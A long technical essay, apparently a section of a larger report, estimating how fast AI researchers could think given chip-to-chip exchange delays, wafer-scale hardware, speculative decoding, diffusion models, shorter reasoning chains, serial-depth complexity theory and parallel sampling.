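Earlier calculations like this, made to estimate how fast AI researchers might think, gave very different answers. In 2022, Steinhardt estimated that a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 160 matrix multiplications in sequence, could complete a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, or 1,400 tokens per second. In 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil put the limit for a typical large model at about 50 tokens per second.

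Steinhardt also proposed that a lab can make each pass k² times as fast if it accepts a k-fold loss of throughput. Suppose each chip multiplies a square block of a matrix with a batch of inputs. If the lab makes the sides of the block and the batch all k times smaller, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do. But the chip works at only 1/k of its full efficiency, because it spends more of its time moving data, so the overall speedup is k². By this rule, an AI researcher that was 5 times as fast as a person could become 125 times as fast if the lab gave up 80% of its throughput.

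Steinhardt acknowledged that his analysis ignored a delay of a few microseconds per layer, which turned out to be the main limit. He estimated 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication, including a delay of about 1.5 microseconds that changing k can't remove. Even by his numbers, then, a pass could get only about three times faster. The delay also depends on the number of chips. Steinhardt's setup spread each multiplication over 512 to 2,048 chips, and for 512 chips Erdil's later formula puts the hops alone at over 40 microseconds per exchange.

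The 2024 estimate erred in the other direction, making the minimum time too long. Erdil assumed 200 sequential multiplications at 100 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds per token. But 100 microseconds is how long an A100 takes for a multiplication large enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The shortest possible multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and a company that wants speed can split up the work and leave circuits idle. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, his method gives 62 tokens per second, but the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served that model at about 150 in 2024.

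Erdil's 2025 formula falls between the two estimates because it allows a company to waste arithmetic but counts the time exchanges take. In the trillion-parameter example, each multiplication takes about 25 microseconds, including the exchange that follows it. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, the simple version gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second.

### How fast future hardware could be

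Erdil's numbers describe Nvidia chips with the software of the time. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, who work at Nvidia Research, studied what better-designed hardware could achieve. Their model, LIMINAL, has nearly the same form as Erdil's:

t = max(arithmetic time, reading time) + exposed time

The exposed time is the time that chips can't overlap with other work, mostly spent on exchanges between chips. LIMINAL assumes three exchanges per layer. Each takes 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among larger groups of up to 128. LIMINAL leaves out software delays and assumes that data always arrives from memory in time.

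Davies and colleagues found that Llama 405B could reach about 750 tokens per second for one user on 128 chips with HBM3e, the memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token, and the 378 exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds.

This is six times Erdil's maximum for the same model. Bandwidth per chip differs by only about a fifth, so nearly all of the gap comes from the exchanges. For 128 chips, Erdil's simple formula gives about 21 microseconds per exchange, 14 times the figure in LIMINAL. Davies and colleagues took their exchange time from the fastest links that engineers had demonstrated in other kinds of machines, so the 750 is better read as a target for designers than as a forecast for existing chips.

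LIMINAL also ranks the models differently, putting DeepSeek-V3, at 661 tokens per second, behind Llama 405B. This is because it assumes the model reads all 671 billion weights at every step, even for a single stream. Erdil's treatment is more accurate for one fast AI researcher.

Davies and colleagues then tried replacing the memory with HBM4 (which has over four times the bandwidth), layers of memory stacked on the chip, or memory built into the chip itself. They also tried a wafer-sized group of chips with faster exchanges. These designs raised the speed of large models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second, even with 128,000 tokens of context. The gains taper off because the exchanges still take time. Even if memory were infinitely fast, 378 exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each would limit Llama 405B to about 1,760 tokens per second. The wafer-sized design exceeds that only because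 it cuts each exchange to as little as 0.8 microseconds.

At 10,000 tokens per second, a model has 100 microseconds for each token. If 378 exchanges took up all of that time, leaving none for reading or arithmetic, each could last only 0.26 microseconds. Davies and colleagues therefore concluded that such speeds need changes to the algorithm (smaller models, shorter contexts, or ways to produce more than one token per pass) as well as to the hardware.

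### How close real chips come

Taneja and colleagues measured how long exchanges take in practice. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. Exchanges made up 30% of that time on eight H200s. In this setup, each of the model's 32 layers needs two exchanges, so each exchange averaged almost 7 microseconds, more than 30 times what LIMINAL assumes for a group of eight.

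Much of that delay was avoidable. Before and after each exchange, the chips wait for a signal that all the others are ready, and these checks accounted for 32% to 62% of the delay. Taneja and colleagues removed one check and replaced the other with a guess, repeating the exchange if the guess was wrong. This shortened exchanges by up to 52% and made the model 18.6% faster, while a sparse model with 397 billion weights became 13.1% faster. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and Chen (2026) brought the overhead of small and medium-sized exchanges to within 7% of the hardware minimum. Once companies adopt such methods, further reductions in the delay will have to come from new hardware or from models that need fewer exchanges.

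Even a single chip, which has no exchanges with other chips, can run much slower than its memory bandwidth allows. Chen timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, with one stream and general-purpose software. Qwen-2.5-7B ran at 81% of the speed that bandwidth allows on the L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, but at only 27% on the H100. The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but the model generated tokens only 4.3 times as fast. *Efficient LLM Inference* reports a similar shortfall for one of Llama 405B's matrix multiplications, which took 736 microseconds on an H100 instead of the predicted 146. Other delays matter less when memory is slow. On Nvidia's desktop machines, which have less bandwidth than an L4, *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) found that dense models took only 12% to 27% longer than the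 time needed to read the weights.

Chen suspected that the H100 was losing time waiting for the computer's main processor to issue each operation. To test this, Chen recorded the whole sequence of operations once and had the chip replay it. The time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100 but by only 3% on the L4, as expected if the delay matters only when memory is fast. However, 11.8 milliseconds is still about three times the limit set by bandwidth.

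Some of the remaining delay occurs on the chip. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) reports that every separate matrix operation takes about 4.6 microseconds to start and finish, even in a replayed sequence. In small models, this added up to 0.3 to 0.65 milliseconds per token. Merging the whole pass into one program cut the launch time to 9.3 microseconds, but the chip still spent at least 0.2 milliseconds per token waiting, because each step needs the previous step's results.

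## Faster chips, several tokens at once and shorter chains

A chain of n tokens takes n × t / k seconds to write, where t is the time for one pass through the network and k is the number of tokens each pass yields. Faster hardware and software reduce t, guessing tokens ahead raises k, and training a model to be brief reduces n. Hardware has delivered the largest gain so far. In August 2026 OpenAI began running GPT-5.6 Sol for a few customers at up to 750 tokens per second, which is up to 14 times the standard speed according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

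### Keeping the weights on the chip

The fast version of Sol runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting it into dozens of smaller chips. An ordinary AI chip fetches the weights from separate memory chips, but Cerebras builds the memory into the processor, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. This kind of memory, SRAM, is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte. According to Cerebras (2026), one wafer holds 44 gigabytes and can read 21 petabytes per second, so it could read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds. An H100 needs 13 milliseconds to read that much.

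A large model doesn't fit into one wafer's 44 gigabytes, so Cerebras puts a few layers on each wafer and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. The wafers exchange data only at these boundaries, whereas GPUs that share every layer have to exchange data several times per layer. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated that a model with 1.6 trillion weights and a million tokens of context needs at least 20 wafers, and that each hop between wafers takes 5 microseconds. Reading 20 full memories in turn takes 42 microseconds and the hops take 100, which would allow 7,000 tokens per second if nothing else took time. If Sol also needs about 20 wafers, memory and hops account for only a tenth of its time per token. The rest presumably goes to arithmetic and to moving data across each wafer. Xie and colleagues expected frontier models to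 reach about 2,000 tokens per second on this hardware, well above what OpenAI has announced.

The main drawback is memory capacity. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, calculated that the money for 24 Cerebras systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The 24 wafers hold about 1 terabyte, compared with 100 for the five racks. That memory has to hold both the model's weights and the stored context of every stream. The design needs many streams, because each wafer sits idle while a token is on the other wafers unless it has another stream to process. Twenty wafers therefore need at least 20 streams to stay busy, each with its own context. Running 256 streams of the 1.6-trillion-weight model would take about 40 wafers, which would cost over $20 million.

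Capacity has also almost stopped growing. Cerebras' first three wafers held 18, 40 and 44 gigabytes, and newer manufacturing processes barely shrink SRAM. The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in August 2026, runs the same wafer design at twice the clock speed, which doubles its bandwidth but not its capacity. It runs gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, at more than 4,400 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. A year earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reported about 3,000 for the same model, so twice the bandwidth came with roughly 1.5 times the speed. Cerebras (2026) advertised the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPU systems, but that number comes from gpt-oss-120B alone and Cerebras didn't name the GPU systems, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches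 the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, spreads a model over many small chips with only 500 megabytes of SRAM each. Engineers can stack extra memory on top of small chips more easily than on wafers, and a future version of Groq's chip will include this stacked memory.

Better software has recovered some of the speed on ordinary GPUs. TileRT merges the whole pass into one program that stays on the chips, much as ForgeMegakernel does for small models. In tests described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, it ran GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, at 494 tokens per second on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The best conventional software reached 136 at the same numerical precision. TileRT's speed fell to 340 when the input grew from 1,000 tokens to 8,000. It also serves only one stream at a time, so a single AI researcher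 occupies all eight chips.

Waiting for better GPUs helps less than one would expect from their specifications. SemiAnalysis puts the growth in memory bandwidth at two to three times per generation, while the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. Nvidia's recent generations came about two years apart, so bandwidth per chip grows by some 40% to 70% a year. In the trillion-parameter example from the previous section, one generation would raise the top speed by only 30% to 50% if exchanges took as long as before. Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, but that is for the combined bandwidth of the world's AI chips. Most of that growth comes from making more chips, which adds streams without speeding them up.

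### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Most frontier models still write at 50 to 70 tokens per second unless the customer pays extra. The standard speeds below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* and its page on GPT-6 Astra. The fast-mode speeds come from Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, which reports speeds a reseller observed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, which gives a guaranteed speed.

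| Model | Mode or hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Standard | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fast | over 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fast | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Standard | 141 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. For Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the same speedup cost six times the standard price early in 2026. Customers don't always get the full speedup. Xie and colleagues found that the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had slowed from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, while the standard mode ran at 40. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode also costs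 twice the standard price, for about 1.6 times the speed.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens in standard mode and $120 in Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March 2027. If the model writes 54 tokens per second in standard mode and 750 in Ultrafast, like the earlier models in the table, ten million tokens would take 51 hours and cost $400 in standard mode. Ultrafast would take less than four hours and cost $1,200, which would be cheap for a lab whose next decision depended on the result.

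Running every AI researcher this way would be much more expensive. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, going from 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The lab's AI researchers would be about ten times as fast, but its chips would generate only about a thirtieth as many tokens in total. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, cite throughput losses of 60% to 80% when a provider limits the time per token to 50 milliseconds, and 85% to 93% at 20 milliseconds, which is close to the hardware's minimum. They argue that providers should drop such limits for agents, because nobody is watching the text appear. Dropping them makes sense for a lab with more tasks than chips, as long as no single task holds up the others. When one does, the lab can run that task in a fast mode and leave the rest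 at ordinary speed. GPUs suit this arrangement better than wafers, since software can switch them between modes within hours.

### Several tokens per pass

A model can check guessed tokens as fast as it reads a prompt. Speculative decoding uses this to get several tokens out of one pass:

1. A small, fast draft model guesses the next g tokens.
2. The large model runs a single pass over all the guesses, as it would for a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for each position and for the token after the last guess.
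3. The software checks the guesses from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the software throws away that guess and all later ones, and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability. If it keeps every guess, it draws one extra token from the large model's last set of probabilities.

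Any given text is exactly as likely as it would be if the large model wrote it alone. If a token is guessed with probability q and the large model gives it probability p, it appears as an accepted guess with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q. The replacement step adds any remaining probability, so the total is p.

Let a be the chance that the software accepts a guess, given that it has accepted all the earlier ones. Each pass yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

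k = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four guesses, this is 3.4 tokens. More guesses help only if the draft model is very good:

| Acceptance rate | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 10 |

The draft model also takes time, since it writes its guesses one after another. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass through the large model, the 3.4 tokens arrive in 1.2 times the time of a normal pass, so the real speedup is 2.8. A sparse model also has to read more experts to check several tokens at once. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses one expert in 32, so if the choices are random, a pass over five tokens reads almost five times as many experts as a pass over one. But the number of exchanges between chips stays the same, and in a fast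 setup those take up much of the time.

Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations of speculative decoding triple the speed of writing at a fixed batch size. It also thinks most large providers already use the technique, in which case the speeds in the table above include the gain.

Harder text speeds up less because the acceptance rate falls. At each position, the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities. A draft model can predict a closing bracket or the rest of a variable name almost perfectly. When the reasoning could go either way, the large model might give two words probabilities of 70% and 30% while the draft model gives them 30% and 70%, so the overlap is only 60%. Suppose half of a chain's tokens are easy, with an acceptance rate of 0.95, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.6. If the draft model guesses four tokens per pass, every 100 tokens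 take about 11 passes for the easy half and 22 for the hard half. The chain averages 3.1 tokens per pass, but the hard half takes two thirds of the time.

A chain of thought is still sequential under speculative decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. The method saves time only where a much smaller model can predict how a step will turn out, and a lab rarely needs its best model for those steps.

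In multi-token prediction, the large model makes its own guesses instead of relying on a separate draft model. It learns during training to predict the token after next (or several more) from the same internal state. DeepSeek reported that V3's guess for the second token was right 85% to 90% of the time, which made the model 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 for a single guess at those rates. According to a SemiWiki forum summary of SemiAnalysis' tests, the technique becomes essential for keeping costs reasonable at 125 to 167 tokens per second per user.

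### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks, fill in many at once rather than strictly in order, and complete or revise the block over several more passes. A model that finishes 256 tokens in 32 passes averages eight tokens per pass. AI := Driven (2026) reports that Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, writes 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips by Inception's own count and about 655 in independent measurements. It is priced as a small model, at 75 cents per million output tokens, so its speed isn't evidence that a frontier model could run that fast.

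This approach can produce inconsistent text because the model chooses the tokens it fills in together without seeing the others. If two blanks could read "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", they may come out as "San Angeles". More passes fix such errors but use up the time saved. Fewer passes also mean fewer sequential steps, which would hurt reasoning if *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* is right that some problems need those steps.

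Google's May 2025 results for Gemini Diffusion are only partly consistent with this. The model wrote 1,479 tokens per second. It did about as well at programming as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, and slightly better on AIME mathematics problems, with 23% against 20%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 40%, against Flash-Lite's 57%. The mathematics result suggests that diffusion doesn't rule out multi-step reasoning, but both models' mathematics scores are far too low to show how diffusion would do on problems that need very long chains.

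### Shorter chains

Models learn to write long chains partly because ordinary reinforcement learning gives a correct answer the same reward however long it took. A length penalty changes the reward to

R = c − βn

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and β sets the price of each token. If β is 0.002 per thousand tokens, then 10,000 extra tokens cost 0.02, and the model benefits from writing them only if they raise its chance of being right by at least two percentage points. Training then removes repetition and needless checking. But a problem that needs 500,000 tokens would cost 1.0, as much as the answer is worth, and the model would learn to give up on it. For research, the penalty would have to depend on the problem, for example by comparing each correct attempt with the length of other correct attempts at the same problem.

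Writing fewer tokens doesn't have to lower a model's score much. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 wrote half as many tokens and scored only two points lower on the Intelligence Index. Different training may shorten the output without even that loss. Artificial Analysis reports that on a later version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 with 60 million tokens in total, while Fable 5.1 scored 50 with 110 million.

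Software can also stop a chain before the model does. It might prompt the model for a provisional answer every few thousand tokens and stop the chain once the answer has stayed the same several times. This saves the time the model would spend rechecking a settled answer. A cap on total length would also cut off the failing runs that Bai and colleagues found so expensive. The risk is that the chain stops at a plausible mistake that the model would have caught an hour later.

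A more radical approach is to reason without writing words. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the internal state from which the model chose it consists of thousands of numbers. If the model passes that state on directly, each step can convey more, so it may need fewer steps. Researchers at Meta tested this in 2024 by applying a method called Coconut to GPT-2, a small model. On logic puzzles that require planning, it needed 14 steps instead of 49, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97%. On grade-school mathematics, it needed 8 steps instead of 25, but accuracy fell from 43% to 34%. People also can't read this reasoning, so they lose a way to check what the model is doing.

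Looped transformers do more computation before each token by running the same layers several times. They save time only if the number of tokens falls by a larger factor than the time per token rises. In November 2026 the company Thinking Machines released a looped transformer with open weights, Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). No frontier model is known to use this design.

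### Which gains multiply

A chain of ten million tokens takes 51 hours at 54 tokens per second. Ultrafast hardware makes it up to 14 times as fast. The CS-4 might multiply that speed by another 1.5, if large models gain as much from it as gpt-oss-120B seems to have done. Halving the chain's length would halve the remaining time. Together, these changes could cut the wait by a factor of up to 42, to about an hour and a quarter.

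The factor of 2 is too high because shorter chains and speculative decoding partly save the same time. The words that a model can most safely leave out are probably the ones that a draft model guesses best. In the example with easy and hard halves, cutting the whole easy half removes only 11 of the 33 passes, so the chain becomes 1.5 times as fast. The total speedup is then about 32, and the wait is a little over an hour and a half.

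Other gains can't be multiplied together. Speculative decoding and diffusion models both rely on the same otherwise idle arithmetic circuits, which a provider that fills its batches is already using. TileRT and wafers remove the same delays, so a lab would use only one of them for a given stream.

Writing tokens faster also doesn't speed up the rest of a task. In tests by Cerebras, Sol's Ultrafast mode finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard mode, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If Ultrafast wrote tokens 14 times as fast, then writing took about 88% of the standard mode's time on the first set of tasks, and things like running tools took the other 12%. Writing 32 times as fast would finish those tasks 7 times as fast as the standard mode, and instant writing would finish them less than 9 times as fast.

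### Gwern's case for much faster models

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern argues that far larger gains remain. A Llama model with 70 billion weights completed a small programming task in 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if enough money and engineering could cut this to about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150. A larger vocabulary and a programming language designed for models would both reduce the number of tokens needed. Engineers could also merge layers or remove those that require the most computation, run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, and eventually build the finished model's weights into the circuits.

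This is compatible with the limits in the previous section, which apply to a given model on chips that have to exchange data. Llama 405B needs 378 exchanges per token, and Gwern would change the model so that it needs fewer. A chip with the weights built in wouldn't have to load them, and a model small enough to fit on one such chip wouldn't need exchanges between chips.

Gwern's 10 milliseconds is a guess, and the factors behind it may overlap as much as shorter chains and speculative decoding do. Shrinking a model usually makes it less capable. Gwern suggests making up for this by running about ten copies and picking the best result. That works for a short program that a computer can test, but it is harder to pick the best research idea. Hardwired chips also take many months to design and manufacture, so if AI researchers were improving their successors quickly, the model on the chip could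 be out of date before the chip was ready.

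## Which reasoning can be shared among parallel attempts

Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups and then rearranges the cups a thousand times. A person following the coin has to go through the rearrangements in order, because where each one puts the coin depends on where the last one left it. A team could finish much sooner by combining rearrangements in pairs. One member works out the combined effect of rearrangements 1 and 2, another takes 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves 500 combined rearrangements. The team then pairs these up in the same way, and after ten rounds in total only one is left, which shows where the coin ended up.

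A language model that writes down the coin's position after every rearrangement takes a thousand sequential steps, although the problem needs only ten. That minimum is the problem's serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before. Extra chips can't reduce the time below what those ten steps take.

### What a chain of thought adds

Computer scientists study serial depth using circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output, and its width is roughly the number of gates that can work at the same time.

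William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of some fixed depth can solve each of these problems however long the input is, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Following the coin is probably not in TC⁰. A larger model may have 120 layers instead of 60, but the number of layers stays fixed when the number of rearrangements rises from a thousand to a million.

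A chain of thought removes this limit, because the number of passes can grow with the problem. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues proved that longer chains can greatly enlarge the set of problems a transformer can solve. They also trained small transformers on four problems. One, adding numbers on a clock face, is easy to do in parallel. The transformers needed a chain of thought for the other three, which were combining rearrangements like those of the cups, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a logic circuit.

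The chain also has to be long enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that if the chain's length grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. Widening the network instead of deepening it doesn't help much either, since the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

These results concern inputs that grow without limit, but the effect also appears in small tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 test of OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model that answered without reasoning first. Each extra text operation a program had to chain together cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, ten more operations would cut the success rate to about a thousandth of what it was.

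### Problems that resist parallel computers

The cup problem needs a long chain from a language model but only a few rounds from a team. To find problems that a team can't speed up this way, complexity theorists compare two classes, P and NC, both of which contain the cup problem. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. NC contains those that a parallel computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's size, using at most a polynomial number of processors.

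Some problems in P are P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for any one of them would yield a fast parallel method for every problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its inputs and a diagram of its logic gates. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate after the gates that feed into it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid waiting for those earlier gates.

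Nobody has proved that P-complete problems resist parallel solution. That belief rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NC, which still appears to be open in December 2026 despite the year's many AI-written proofs. A proof of it isn't among the results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the theoretical computer science in OpenAI's October release. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November concerned circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it provides no technique for separating the ordinary complexity classes. The better-known conjecture P ≠ NP is also open, and Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to it. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle P ≠ NC.

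Most experts believe both conjectures, but in 2026 AI systems refuted a related and widely used one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. Researchers also occasionally discover that a particular problem can be solved quickly in parallel. In June 2026, five researchers showed that bipartite matching is in NC, a question that had been open since the 1980s (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). The task is to pair up two groups of people so that everyone gets a partner they are willing to date. Fast parallel methods that use random numbers already existed, so the new result matters more for theory than for practice.

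Even if P ≠ NC is true, a lab could still use parallel processors to greatly speed up some P-complete problems, which theorists call inherently serial. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve a system of linear equations, removes one variable at a time. The version that computers use starts each stage by finding the largest coefficient, and working out which rows it will choose is P-complete. For 1,000 equations, a single processor needs about 333 million multiplications. But a million processors can update all the coefficients of a stage at once and find the largest one in about ten rounds of comparisons. This reduces the whole calculation to around 13,000 sequential steps, about 25,000 times fewer than on a single processor.

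Elimination is also the usual way to compute a determinant, a number that shows whether the equations have a unique solution. But another method computes it without the 1,000 stages. Its depth is a constant times the square of log n, and that square is about 100 for n = 1,000.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses this theory to argue that parallel computation alone isn't enough for advanced reasoning. It calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the class TC, which is the same as NC. Its four examples are cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

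The case is strongest for cellular automata. Rule 110, for example, updates a row of black and white cells, choosing each cell's next color based only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Eight simple rules cover every case, yet the system can imitate any computer program. A general shortcut for predicting its later rows would therefore be a shortcut for running programs.

For mathematical questions, the argument is that a school word problem resembles the circuit value problem, which is P-complete, because both are networks of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. This resemblance doesn't establish much about real questions, because P-completeness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. A word problem has perhaps two to eight steps, and several of them may be independent.

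The paper also proves that a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network can't solve problems outside TC⁰, even with infinitely many passes, because its result settles after a number of passes that doesn't grow with the problem's size. The theorem doesn't apply if the space of possible answers grows more complex as the problem gets larger. A diffusion model that writes a long text block by block might also avoid this limit, since each new block can build on the finished ones.

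Liu, Preechakul and colleagues state the main limits of their hypothesis. A problem can be inherently serial in the worst case even if most instances people care about are easy to divide. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems harder than P, the amount of computation matters more than its order. This last point may apply to a lot of research, because someone looking for a proof or a better training method has a huge number of candidates and can often test one without waiting for the results of the others.

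Researchers can also avoid some long serial computations by asking a question that needs less detail. Predicting where every air molecule in a room will be in ten seconds requires simulating a long series of collisions, but *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* notes on its companion page that predicting temperature and pressure doesn't require tracking molecules. Similarly, a lab that wants to know whether a new training method works may be able to predict the model's final score without predicting each of its weights.

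Theory thus makes it likely that some reasoning can't be divided, but it doesn't give the serial depth of any particular research project.

### Independent attempts

The simplest way to use more chips is parallel sampling, which means running k attempts at the same problem and keeping one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

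P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

If each independent attempt has a small probability p of success, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Suppose an attempt takes a day and succeeds 1% of the time. One AI researcher who keeps starting over will need 100 days on average, while 300 copies working in parallel will probably have the answer after one day. Parallel sampling can therefore replace a long search if the search consists of separate tries. Many chains of thought are partly like this, because the model tries an approach, gives up and tries another that uses little from the first.

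In an early demonstration, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), 250 attempts raised the share of real software problems solved at least once from 15.9% to 56%. But success usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average value of p, because problems differ in difficulty. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 36 billion weights on programming contests and tested it on 456 hard problems. A single attempt was right about 38% of the time. If that had been the chance on every problem, 16 attempts would have solved 99.95% of them. But at least one of 16 attempts was right on only about 61% of the problems, and 256 attempts raised this to only 73%, because the model's chance on the remaining problems was very low. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern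 more generally, with each further problem often taking exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved.

Attempts by the same model are also likely to share its mistakes. If the model tends to apply a theorem where it doesn't hold, nearly all of its attempts may do so, and a thousand copies then contribute little more than one. Labs can reduce this problem by mixing models or assigning each copy a different approach.

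Finally, something has to recognize the right answer. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 300 attempts, it will accept about three right answers and three wrong ones, so picking one of them at random will be right only about half the time. Without a checker, we can choose the most common answer, but this works only if the right answer is the one that attempts produce most often. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, running more attempts makes choosing the wrong answer more likely.

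In the programming experiment, the model checked its own solutions. With eight attempts per problem, at least one solution was right on about 54% of problems, but the model picked a right one on only 48% when it checked each solution eight times, and on 43% when it checked each once. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model's ability to tell right from wrong solutions was the main bottleneck. Mathematics has a better option, because proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof. The only reliable way to check a research idea may be to run an experiment that takes days.

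### One long chain or many short ones

In some tasks, short attempts are almost useless. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, gave models a kind of maze as a shuffled list of connections, with a starting point and two possible goals, only one of which could be reached. The maze had a series of junctions, and at each one a model that couldn't look ahead had to guess which way was shorter. They trained small transformers with different styles of reasoning. One style was to write down only the shortest path. With d junctions, a random walker manages this with probability

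p = 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

and the trained model did about as well as the random walker. With three junctions, p is 1 in 48, and the formula for parallel sampling gives about 140 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the path. Five junctions would take 2,300 attempts and ten would take 2.4 million. A model that had learned to explore the maze and back out of dead ends solved the five-junction mazes every time, in a single longer chain.

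Three language models with 32 billion weights each showed a similar trend on a smaller maze. They needed about a thousand tokens per chain to do noticeably better than guessing, and voting among many shorter chains didn't help. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further helped less and less, and adding more chains could improve results with less compute.

However, the exponential gap is between one long chain and many attempts that don't communicate. The maze problem is in NC, so processors that communicate can solve it quickly in parallel. Each member of a team could map the area around one point, then merge maps with its neighbors, roughly doubling the length of the mapped stretches each round. The theorem therefore shows that independent attempts are a bad way to divide this problem.

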